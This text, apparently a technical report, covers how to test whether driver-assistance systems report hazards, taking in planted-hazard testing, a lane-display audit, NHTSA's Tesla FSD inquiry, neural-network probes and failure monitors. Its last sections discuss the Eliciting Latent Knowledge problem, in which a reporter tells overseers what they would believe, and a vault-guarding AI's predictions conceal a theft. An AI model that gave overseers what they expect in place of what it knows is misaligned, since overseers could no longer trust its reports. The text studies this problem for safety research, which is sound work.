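The car reports the lorry 90% of the time when the lorry is the only hazard, but only 60% of the time when there is debris in front of it. A tester who planted one hazard at a time would have rated the car well on both. If she had tested only the two hazards together, she would have found the 60% rate but couldn't have told whether the debris affected it. She also needs scenes without a lorry, because a car that always warned of a lorry would get a perfect score in the scenes that have one.

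With 300 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 30-point drop is about 6.5 points either way, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller drops take more runs to detect. She would need nearly 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%.

She can vary the scene further to get some idea of why the car fails to report the lorry. If the reports return when she moves the debris so that the two warnings no longer coincide, the alerts were probably competing for space on the display. If the reports stop abruptly between 64 and 66 mph, the likely cause is a rule like Ford's. If they decline gradually as the light fades, that suggests a problem with sensing or recognition. These patterns are only clues, since different faults can produce the same one.

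Each run has to last until the warning is due. If a run under the 2.5-second rule assumed earlier ended when the car reached the debris, the tester would record a missed warning before the warning was due.

She should also record when each warning sounds, and count it as a miss if it leaves the driver too little room to stop. By that standard, a car that followed the 2.5-second rule perfectly would still fail every run at 70 mph.

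### How many runs are enough

A car that reports the lorry in all 300 runs may still miss some lorries. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be about 5% (0.99^300). The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%.

If no run has a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that the car misses fewer than one lorry in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 runs with no misses. One miss in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

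This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, but repeats of one scene rarely are. Suppose she used ten lorries 30 times each, and the software either always or never recognises a given lorry. Her 300 runs would count as only ten independent ones, and the limit would be about 26%. She would learn far more from 300 different lorries. The limit also applies only to the kind of scene she tested. If all her lorries had their lights on, it would not apply to unlit ones.

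### Freezing the scene and asking questions

Human-factors researchers make a similar comparison with the truth to measure how much of a scene a person has taken in. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, an experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. The questions cover all three levels of awareness, such as what was in the lane ahead, whether it was moving, and whether the car was about to hit it. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's record. Kunze's test of the heartbeat display worked this way.

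Participants answer before they know how the scene will end, so the outcome can't bias their answers, whereas it may have biased the awareness ratings in the silent-failure experiment. However, the pauses interrupt the task, and the answers depend on memory. Several questions about stopped vehicles would also teach participants to look for them, so the experimenter has to mix in questions about other things.

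A tester can score a car's perception display in much the same way. She stops a recording at random moments and compares the objects listed on the display with what she knows was on the road. For the three levels, she checks whether the lorry is on the list, whether the display marks it as stationary, and whether the planned path stops short of it. She chooses the moments at random because otherwise a box that flickers on for a fifth of the time would count as a detection.

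However, the share of objects listed is a poor score. Suppose the frozen scene contains eight cars in other lanes, the debris and the lorry, and the car lists everything except the lorry. It has listed nine objects out of ten, or 90%. The tester could instead weight each object by the harm that ignoring it would cause, with 1 for each car in another lane, 2 for the debris and 40 for the lorry. The car would then get 10 points out of 50, or 20%.

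The weights are a matter of judgement, and a tester who chose them after seeing the results could produce almost any score. She should fix them beforehand and base them on something measurable, such as the speed at which the car would hit the object if nothing changed. Alternatively, she can give a planning program the true list of objects, then the car's list, and measure how much the plan changes. Omitting another car two lanes away would hardly change the plan, but omitting the lorry would change it from stopping to driving into the lorry. The result depends on how sensibly the program plans.

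Even a weighted average can hide a few disasters among thousands of good results, so testers should publish the number of missed lorries separately. Clubic's *Des vidéos de conducteurs de Tesla diffusées au moment où l’Europe doit* reports Tesla's claim that its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system succeeded in more than 99% of 230,000 test scenarios. That could still mean almost 2,300 failures, and the percentage doesn't show how dangerous they were. Tesla chose which figures to publish, and no independent body audited them.

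A tester can also pause the test at the same moment for the driver and the car, and count how often neither has detected the lorry. Suppose the car misses 10% of lorries and the driver misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 2% of lorries. But if the driver can't see any of the lorries the car misses because it's dark, both will miss 10%. Separate tests of the driver and the car can't distinguish between these cases.

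### Auditing a lane display without an answer key

Testers can plant hazards only on a closed road or in a simulator. On public roads, they usually have no complete record of what the car should have detected. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, avoided this problem for lane keeping assist, which helps steer a car within its lane. In the United States, 86% of model year 2023 vehicles have it. The display typically shows whether the system has detected the lane markings, and Yang and colleagues wanted to know how often it shows that perception has degraded.

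They used 39,800 seconds of driving, about 11 hours, in 13 models: eight from Toyota and Lexus, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. The recordings came from a collection of difficult driving, so they contain more trouble than an ordinary commute. For each second, Yang and colleagues had three signals:

- **The display**, which showed the lane as "detected" or "not detected".
- **A second camera**, fixed to the windscreen and running comma.ai's openpilot software. They counted it as unsure when its confidence in the lane line was below 0.5.
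- **The driver's steering**, which they counted as hard if the torque rose above that vehicle's 95th percentile within the next three seconds.

Any of the three can be wrong. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. Yang and colleagues borrowed the medical solution, a latent-class model. Their version assumes that each second belongs to one of two hidden classes, "good" or "degraded", where "degraded" means that the markings are hard to perceive.

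If π is the share of degraded seconds, the chance of any particular combination of readings is:

Pr(combination) = π × a₁ × a₂ × a₃ + (1 − π) × b₁ × b₂ × b₃

Each *a* is the chance that one signal gives its reading in a degraded second, which is the signal's sensitivity if it indicates trouble and one minus the sensitivity if it doesn't. Each *b* is the chance of that same reading in a good second, which is one minus the specificity if the signal indicates trouble and the specificity if it doesn't. Multiplying these chances is valid only if the signals' errors are independent.

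Three signals with two possible readings each can combine in eight ways. A computer adjusts π, the three sensitivities and the three specificities until the formula reproduces how often each combination occurred. This works because accurate signals agree more often than they would by chance. The extra agreement within each pair depends on how accurate both signals are, so comparing all three pairs shows which signals are more accurate.

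With only three signals, we cannot check whether the errors were independent. The eight frequencies have to add up to 100%, so only seven of them can vary freely, and estimating the model's seven unknowns uses all seven.

### What the display left out

The model put 13% of the seconds in the degraded class and gave these estimates for the three signals.

| Signal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
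| Display | 47% | 84% |
| Second camera | 80% | 99% |
| Hard steering | 29% | 94% |

The display therefore reported fewer than half of the degraded seconds. Its sensitivity was 44% for Hyundai, 46% for Toyota and Lexus, and 79% for Honda.

When the display read "detected", it was right 92% of the time, but a light stuck on "detected" would have been right 87% of the time. A driver who sees "detected" can therefore lower her estimate of the chance of degraded perception only from 13% to about 8%. A reading of "not detected" was right just 30% of the time, and that share would be even lower in routine driving, where degraded seconds are rarer.

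The estimates can also be used to judge a particular second with Bayes' rule. Suppose the display reads "detected", the second camera is unsure, and the driver is not steering hard. The two parts of the formula are:

- Degraded: 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.0391
- Good: 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0069

Degraded seconds make up 0.0391 of the 0.0460 total, so perception is about 85% likely to be degraded even though the display shows no problem. The next table repeats this calculation for all four combinations of display and camera when the driver is not steering hard.

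| Display | Second camera | Chance that perception is degraded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected | Confident | 1% |
| Not detected | Confident | 6% |
| Detected | Unsure | 85% |
| Not detected | Unsure | 96% |

The camera's reading matters far more than the display's. The 85% also depends heavily on the camera's specificity, and falls to about 66% if the specificity is 97% instead of 99%. Published values range from 97% to 100%.

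Yang and colleagues also counted episodes in which the second camera's readings stayed uncertain for at least two seconds, a method that does not rely on the model. In half of these episodes, the display never changed to "not detected". The share was 54% for Hyundai, 50% for Toyota and 10% for Honda. When the display did change, it usually did so within a second. A driver who suspects that the car has lost the lane therefore gains little by waiting for the display to confirm it.

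Faded markings did not reliably make the display more likely to report a problem. Hyundai's and Honda's displays read "not detected" more often on faded markings than on clear ones, but Toyota's did so less often, in 21% of seconds on faded markings compared with 31% on clear ones. Toyota's display seems to have lost the lane about as often on faded markings but recovered sooner, though the faster recovery could be chance. Because the total time at "not detected" can fall even when the display loses the lane just as often, a tester should record both how often the display switches to "not detected" and how long it stays there.

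### What happened while the display was silent

For 216 seconds in every hour of driving, the display read "detected" while the second camera's lane detection was uncertain. In 78% of those seconds, mostly in sharp turns at low speed, the driver was applying enough force to the wheel to count as in control. For the remaining 48 seconds an hour, the car was largely steering itself, and the display gave no sign of the uncertainty.

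In those seconds the car's position in the lane varied more. Yang and colleagues measured the standard deviation of that position over the next three seconds. The median was 12.2 cm, compared with 4.2 cm when the display read "detected", the camera's output was not uncertain and, as before, the driver was not in control. After they allowed for speed, bends and vehicle model, the difference was 5.4 cm. The car moved sideways by more than half a metre in 46% of these three-second periods, compared with 6%.

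This is an association, and part of it may be due to measurement error. The second camera also measured the car's position in the lane, and its readings are noisier when its confidence is low. Yang and colleagues note that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where readings are most reliable. That is only partly reassuring, because the camera's confidence was by definition low in every silent second.

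### How far to trust the audit

The two cameras look at the same road, so they may fail together. If they do, the model will count their shared errors as accuracy and overestimate the display's performance. Yang and colleagues refitted the model with the link between the cameras' errors set at a quarter, half and all of its largest possible value. The display's estimated sensitivity was 42%, 39% and 45%, respectively, so the main finding holds.

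Bends are harder to rule out as a problem. A tight bend can make the second camera's readings uncertain and also make the driver steer hard, even if the lane markings are perfect. Hard steering was much more common after silent seconds, but the association disappeared once Yang and colleagues allowed for how sharply the road turned. Some of the seconds that the model classes as degraded may therefore come from bends rather than from places with poor markings.

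Yang and colleagues reply that the result doesn't depend on the steering signal. The display showed "not detected" in 45% of the seconds when the second camera was unsure, close to the model's 47%. But if so, the audit is largely a comparison with one other camera. If the second camera loses the lane while the car's own camera still has a good view, "detected" is correct, and the audit may count it as a failure. As a next step, Yang and colleagues suggest having people label a sample of the video, which would help settle this.

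The differences between makes are suggestive at best. Honda's score comes from one model and 80 one-minute clips, and the plausible range for Toyota runs from 20% to 67%. The cars also drove on different roads. Hyundai and Honda broadcast graded confidence values, which Yang and colleagues had to convert to "detected" or "not detected". For Honda they used a cut-off of 0.5, the same as for the second camera, which could explain some of the agreement between Honda's system and that camera.

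The same method could audit other indicators, such as those that show a driver whether cruise control or emergency braking is available. It would be less useful for the stopped lorry, because eleven hours of driving contain thousands of seconds with doubtful lane markings but probably no unlit lorries. A tester would still have to plant one.

### The Tesla inquiry

Crash investigations begin with cases in which a missing warning may have mattered. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a system the driver must supervise, and it relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when conditions such as glare degraded the cameras' view and to alert the driver.

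On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six recent ones not yet analysed. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

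Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. According to NHTSA's summary of the earlier stage, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it in each of these crashes. A car can't warn of a vehicle it hasn't detected, but it can still warn that its cameras are performing poorly. In these crashes, FSD gave that warning too late or not at all.

Tesla started work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

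In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, many of which a tester would also want to make. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how often the visibility software was right and wrong, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not. It also asks which conditions the software can't recognise, how long an alert takes after an obstruction comes into view, and what the screen would have shown the driver before each crash. Finally, it requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes.

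NHTSA has also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime, which Electrek (2026) describes as softening the warning. The change could be reasonable if the alert was often false, since false alarms make people respond less. But the officers of the Royal Majesty missed a silent code on a small screen for more than 30 hours, so a carmaker should have good evidence before it makes an alert quieter. NHTSA has asked for any studies Tesla carried out. It has also asked whether changes meant to reduce needless braking made the software miss more real cases of poor visibility.

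The answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the individual crashes, the design of the alerts and the reduction of needless braking. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. The inquiry was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

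That article followed another crash. On 13 October, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and would need the car's logs to find out what it detected.

In their lane-keeping audit, Yang and colleagues could count missing warnings but had no crashes to connect them with. NHTSA has crash records, but no count of the times FSD's cameras lost their view without a warning and no crash followed. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported because of gaps Tesla described in its data and labelling.

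### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171, which applies in Europe, covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Clubic reports that it requires cars to monitor the driver's gaze, gestures and head position, and to give escalating alerts if she stops paying attention. Some American Tesla drivers told NBC News that they had fooled their cars' cameras with sunglasses or ordinary glasses and slept while the car drove. But even perfect monitoring would show only that the driver was watching the road, so a car could pass a test of its monitoring and still leave the lorry off its display.

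The international standard ISO 21448 is more relevant to the problem of partial reports. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when glare blinds a camera or a rule makes the system ignore a stationary vehicle. Developers who follow it look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, test the dangerous scenarios they know about, and search for ones they don't. They could include a lorry behind debris as a test scenario if someone thought of it.

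However, ISO 21448 describes a process rather than a specific test. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. The standard does not prescribe the four-version test, a number of runs, or a maximum share of hazards that a display may omit. Standards for lane keeping set minimum performance requirements, but Yang and colleagues note that no generally accepted procedure exists for evaluating these systems beyond checking that they comply.

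A regulator could fill part of this gap by requiring carmakers to publish the results of planted-hazard tests, including the number of runs and every missed lorry. Independent testers could repeat the tests without the carmaker's help. But the tests would not distinguish a car that never detected the lorry from one that detected it and withheld the warning. The first may need better sensors or recognition software, while the second may need only a different rule for when to warn.

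## Looking inside the system for hazards it has not reported

In the planted-hazard example, the car gave no lorry warning in 120 of the 300 runs in which debris lay in front of the lorry. A tester with access to the software can search those 120 runs for traces of the lorry at each stage between the sensors and the display. Her method depends on how the engineers built the software.

### Object lists and end-to-end networks

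A modular system uses separate programs to detect objects, predict their paths and plan the car's own path. Each program passes its results to the next in a format that the engineers chose, usually a list of each object's type, position and speed. If the car saved those lists, the tester can often find the fault by reading them. If the lorry is visible in the camera recording but missing from the list, the software failed to recognise it. If the lorry is on the list but no program requested a warning, a forecast or a rule probably screened it out. Investigators traced the cause of the Tempe crash this way.

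An end-to-end network is a single neural network trained to turn a car's sensor data into a path, or directly into steering and braking. The only things between its input and output are activations, the numbers the network computes at each stage. A tester may therefore find no entry for a lorry, even if the lorry affected the car's path.

Many networks fall between these two designs. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) examines three networks that keep separate groups of activations for other road users, the car itself and the map. This separation narrows down where to look for a lorry, but the tester still has to decode the activations, usually with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on them.

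### Training a probe

The tester starts by collecting pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the hazard is present. For the lorry, both scenes in a pair should contain the debris, or the probe might learn to detect debris instead. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues made such pairs in a driving simulator for *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). At each of six distances from 5 to 50 metres, they produced 500 images with a pedestrian ahead and 500 without, and they did the same with a traffic barrel. They tested small vision-language models of the kind that could run on a car's own computer, including one fine-tuned for driving.

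Next she runs every scene through the network and saves the activations at a chosen layer, which is one stage of the computation. An image can produce far too many activations to store for thousands of scenes, so Theodoridis and colleagues averaged them over the whole image. Averaging discards information about where things are, so for questions that depended on left and right, they also averaged the two sides of the image separately.

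She then trains the probe, which computes a score from the activations *a*:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the score is positive for scenes with a lorry and negative for scenes without one. The network stays unchanged. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could learn to recognise lorries from whatever image detail remained in the activations. Its success would then be weak evidence that the network itself had recognised them.

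The probe's score on its own training scenes means almost nothing. In the language layers, Theodoridis and colleagues had about 4,000 numbers for each image and only 800 training images for each distance. A probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so they tested their probes on images from a simulated town not used in training. They also tried the pedestrian probes on real photographs of people about 5 metres away, and most still worked very well. A tester should keep both scenes of a pair together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe may recognise the background.

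Finally, she compares the result with controls:

- **Shuffled labels.** *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. A real result should beat at least 95% of those scores.
- **Random activations.** *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports feeding trained probes random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations. The error was about four times higher, so the probes had not just learned to give a typical answer.
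- **Raw input.** Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained the same kind of probe on the network's input. If that probe does equally well, the network's processing has not made the information any easier to read.

The network may contain the information even if a probe fails these comparisons. It may encode the information in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out, or the averaging may have destroyed it.

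### What probes have found in driving models

In all the models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, probes detected the pedestrian or barrel almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but less accurately at 30 to 50 metres. Most of the loss in accuracy arose in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language part of the model receives it. The language part recovered some of the loss, perhaps because it had access to the question, which indicated what to look for.

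In the simulator's wide-angle images, the running example's lorry, 150 metres away, would be about 16 pixels wide and 26 high, roughly the size of the barrel at 50 metres. The images of pedestrians and barrels also excluded night scenes. A car's forward camera may have a narrower view, which would make the lorry appear larger, but these results give little reason to assume that a small model would encode an unlit lorry at that range.

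The models encoded some facts about an object much better than others. Probes on the averaged activations could detect a pedestrian but did poorly at identifying which way the pedestrian was facing. A tester would therefore need separate probes for whether the lorry is present and whether it is stationary, since success with the first is little evidence of success with the second.

Jeon and colleagues studied driving policies, which are networks that choose a car's movements. The policies received a list of the surrounding vehicles rather than camera images, so a dirty lens or a missed detection couldn't explain their errors. The probes tried to predict which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The probes were more accurate with the policies' activations than with the raw input, but much of the gain came from vehicles making simple movements,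 such as driving straight.

In simulated near-collisions, the policies often did not form a prediction for the dangerous vehicle in time, although they had performed well in ordinary driving, where one type covered 99% of the distance to its goals on average. This failure is closer to the case of the stopped lorry than a blank sensor is, because the vehicle was in the data but the network was late in assigning it importance.

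### How many of a probe's alarms are right

Suppose a lorry probe has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. In a test set where half the scenes contain a lorry, 95% of its alarms are right. If the tester then runs it on 1,000 recorded scenes, of which 20 (2%) contain a lorry, it flags 19 of those 20 scenes and 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or about 28%, are right.

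The probe is still useful for searching recordings, because the tester watches 68 clips instead of 1,000 and finds all but one of the lorries. It would be much less welcome as a live warning, because so many of its alarms are false. To make half the alarms right at the same sensitivity, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 1.9%. The problem is worse on real motorways. If one scene in 10,000 contained a stopped lorry, only about one alarm in 500 would be right at the 5% rate.

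The lack of an alarm is more informative. In the example, one of the 932 unflagged scenes contains a lorry, so the probability of a lorry falls from 2% to about 0.1%. This holds only for lorries like those in the test set, and the probe may miss the same unlit lorries that the car misses.

### Information the system encodes but doesn't use

Even if the probe finds the lorry encoded in the network's activations, the car may still drive as though the lane were empty. Networks encode a great deal that doesn't affect their output. This is often harmless, as with a lorry's colour.

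Several 2025 experiments found that vision-language models failed to use information their vision encoders contained. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined three models that could not correctly list the coordinates of objects in a chart. Linear probes recovered those coordinates from the vision encoders with 100% accuracy on test data, but were less accurate in the language layers. Theodoridis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, in which models did worse on visual tasks than their vision encoders did, although the visual information remained accessible in the later parts of the model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, likewise compared models' answers with probes at three stages of processing to find which part of the design was at fault.

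Theodoridis and colleagues call it a perceptual failure when a probe can't find the information the answer needs, and a cognitive failure when the probe finds it but the model still answers wrongly. An engineer who mistakes a cognitive failure for a perceptual one may spend months improving a camera that was already good enough.

Later work suggests that the two kinds of failure can occur together. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 images on which one model's answers hardly changed when the researchers altered the picture. Probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished the altered images from the originals 72% to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. So the encoders had registered many of the changes, but they may have missed a fair number of others.

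A system can also hold information well before that information affects its output. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, examined three models layer by layer on twelve benchmarks. Probes could read the evidence for the correct answer in the middle layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. A tester who probed only the middle layers would correctly conclude that the network had the evidence, but would not know whether the answer depended on it.

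### Changing the activations to test for use

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, the tester changes that information inside the network and checks whether the car's plan changes. She takes a scene with a lorry and alters the activations along the direction given by the probe's weights until the probe no longer detects the lorry, then runs the rest of the network. If the planned braking disappears, the network was probably using the information. She can also add the lorry's direction to the activations for an empty scene and check whether the car plans to brake.

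Theodoridis and colleagues tried this by asking their models for brief descriptions of images. When they pushed the activations away from "person", a model that had described someone crossing a road described the same road without the person. In the description of another image, one traffic barrel became two. The rest of the description usually stayed accurate. The method did not work for the direction in which a pedestrian or bicycle was moving, which fits with how poorly the probes had detected it.

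A large enough change in any direction might disrupt the output, so the tester should also make random changes of the same size. She should measure planned speed or steering as well, because a change in the description doesn't show that the part of the network that controls the car uses the same information.

In one case studied by Jeon and colleagues, another vehicle was travelling to the car's left. The policy mispredicted that vehicle's movement, and its plan curved away from the straight path it should have taken. When the researchers corrected the prediction inside the network, the plan moved back towards the straight path. This is good evidence that planning depends on the internal prediction. However, they also used a probe to read the plan, so the result concerns the network's internal plan and doesn't establish that a car would have avoided a crash.

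A network may also use information badly. Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random from simulated scenes, which should have made driving easier, but the policies drove worse. They concluded that the policies partly relied on other vehicles in ways that had nothing to do with avoiding them. A tester who found that a policy uses information about the vehicle ahead would still have to check that the policy slows for a stopped vehicle.

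### Why a heat map is weaker evidence

A saliency map, a heat map of what most affected a network's output, seems to give the same answer more quickly. If the map is bright over the lorry, a supervisor would naturally conclude that the network has taken the lorry into account.

The tester can check the map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. The network can no longer recognise anything, so the map should change completely. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular methods produced much the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Such a map may be bright over the lorry just because a lorry has strong edges.

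A dark patch over the lorry can mislead as well. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing to measure how much each part of a network's internal processing affects its answer. The most influential positions in the image were often outside the object in question. Networks can move information between positions as they process an image, so a network might use the lorry even when the most influential activations are at a patch of road beside it.

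### Matching the result to a remedy

The tester uses the probe to judge whether the network has probably encoded the lorry, changes the activations to test whether the network uses that information, and checks the recording to see whether the car reported the lorry. She can then look up the combination of results.

| Encoded? | Used? | Reported? | Diagnosis | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
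| No | No | No | The car did not sense or recognise the lorry | Better sensors, or training on more lorries like this one |
| Yes | No | No | The information does not reach the part that drives or the part that warns | Retrain the planner to depend on it, or connect a separate warning |
| Yes | Yes | No | The car responds to the lorry but withholds the warning | Change the warning rule or the display |
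| Yes | No | Yes | The car announces the lorry but does not respond to it | Correct the planner; until then, tell drivers that a warning does not mean the car will brake |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The car works as intended in this scene | Check that the warning comes early enough |
| No | No | Yes | The report may be a guess or a false alarm that happened to be right | Run the scene without the lorry and see whether the report stays the same |

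The "No" in the first column is the least certain entry, because a probe can miss information that is there. The tester should try other layers, keep more of the spatial detail and look at the raw recording before she asks for a new camera.

The 120 silent runs may have different causes. Perhaps the network failed to encode the lorry in 70 of them, encoded it without using it in 30, and slowed for it without giving a warning in 20. A new warning rule would fix only those last 20. If the engineers retrain the network, the tester also has to retrain the probe, because the activations that encoded a lorry in the old version may encode something else in the new one.

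### Monitors that run during the drive

Engineers can also leave a monitor running in the car. One kind detects unfamiliar input by comparing the current image or activations with those from the training data, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. This could detect heavy fog or a badly smeared lens, and so give an uncertainty display a sign of trouble even when the car has missed an object entirely. But unfamiliar scenes are often safe, so the monitor can raise false alarms. It can also miss a hazard in a scene that looks ordinary. For example, a dark motorway with an unrecognised lorry on it may resemble thousands of dark, empty motorways in the training data.

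Liang and colleagues built a monitor that predicts failure instead. Their probe reads the activations of a driving network and estimates whether the car will crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. The probe gives separate weights to the activations for other road users, the car and the map, then combines the scores so that one alarming element can stand out among many harmless ones. They trained it on simulated drives along 132 routes, tuned it on another 44 and tested it on 44 more.

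The usual score for such a monitor is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous moment above a randomly chosen safe one, where guessing scores 0.5. On the DriveTransformer network, the probe scored 0.833, while the best of the other monitors, which looked for instability in the car's recent plans and controls, scored 0.715.

At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of safe moments, the two monitors gave advance warning of similar shares of failures, 49.7% for the probe and 50.5% for the other. On another network, UniAD, the probe gave advance warning of 72.5% of failures, compared with 57.3% for the other monitor. A 5% rate means about three seconds of false alarm in every minute of safe driving, which few drivers would tolerate.

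When the probe caught a DriveTransformer failure, its warning came about 1.4 seconds ahead on average, slightly less than the 1.5 seconds that attentive drivers took to respond in the simulator study the NTSB cited. Counting warnings up to three seconds ahead raises the average only to about 1.8 seconds. Software could start braking in that time, but a driver doing 70 mph could hardly use it.

The monitor also relied mostly on the activations that describe the car itself. On a new set of 220 routes, it caught 68% of failures with all its inputs, 63% without the activations for other road users, and 41% without those for the car. So it seems to detect mainly that the car's own movement or plan is going wrong. This could be a weakness in a silent failure, because a car that has missed a lorry may have a steady plan to keep going. Even if the monitor raised an alarm, it would not tell the driver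 that there was a lorry.

The results carried over fairly well to new routes. With the threshold fixed in advance, the probe detected between 50% and 72% of failures, depending on the network and the routes, and gave false alarms in 3% to 6% of safe moments. All the drives took place in the same simulator, and Liang and colleagues note that the probe would need separate validation for real roads.

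### What a language model can put into words

The model in a car that answers questions might also encode the lorry and use that information but be unable to mention it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied how this can happen in Anthropic's Claude models, using text rather than driving scenes.

Researchers wanted to separate the activations that a model can put into words from the rest. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the model's later output, and averaged this effect over 1,000 varied passages of text. This gave them a direction in the activations for every word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in a word's direction makes the model more likely to use that word, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, the table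 of derivatives that it averages.

They then recorded how the model represented various concepts and split each representation into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation, measured by variance, but it controlled nearly everything the model reported. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, Gurnee and colleagues swapped its chosen item for another. Swapping the expressible part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, with a change of the same size, did so in only 5%. That effect disappeared when they held the expressible part fixed.

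The remainder still affects what the model does. When the model continued text with fixed line lengths, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no number appeared in the lens, and changing the expressible count from the forties to the sixties did not move the line break. Asking the model how long the line was brought the count into a form it could report. Numbers then appeared in the lens, and the model answered 46, or 65 when the researchers made the same change.

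If models that drive are organised in the same way, a car might slow for a lorry but leave it out of a general description, even though its perception is working and it is concealing nothing. A direct question might bring the lorry into the answer, so the supervisor has reason to ask about particular places after requesting a full list. No question would draw out information that the model cannot express. To find that information, the tester would need to use a probe that reads all the activations, then test whether changing them alters the braking.

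Nobody has shown this for driving. Gurnee and colleagues describe their lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single unit of text in the model's vocabulary, so it might find "truck" but not "unlit lorry in our lane". Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside account of the method, reproduced a small example on an openly available model.

### When the people who label the scenes can't see the hazard

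A probe's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its labels. If the tester places the lorry herself, she knows it is there even when the recording doesn't show it. If she pays people to label ordinary night recordings, they will mark a lane as empty when it holds a lorry they can't see. A probe trained on those labels may learn to predict what a viewer would believe rather than what the network has encoded.

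*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a general version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have represented the theft.

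One solution is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the system's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it will also be right when they are not. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts what the system has represented into words, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers only when the video is misleading, which is when people need the reporter.

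Suppose the car's radar has detected the lorry but the camera shows only darkness. The translator would report a lorry, while the simulator would report a clear lane. If the labellers have marked even a few such scenes as clear, training will favour the simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues proposed training methods and then tried to imagine a case in which each one would fail. Their first proposals improve the labels. Someone who has secretly tampered with the camera could label the result, since she knows more than a person watching the video. Her labels would rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer, but not one that reasons as well as the best-informed human. That reporter would still fail if the system exploited something that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but explaining what the system has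 learned might take far more resources than training it did. People could also adopt the system's own way of modelling the world, but that model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond.

Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What training would penalise | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
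| Complexity | Imitating a whole person's reasoning takes more machinery than translating a few concepts | If the system is very large, translation could be more complex than imitation |
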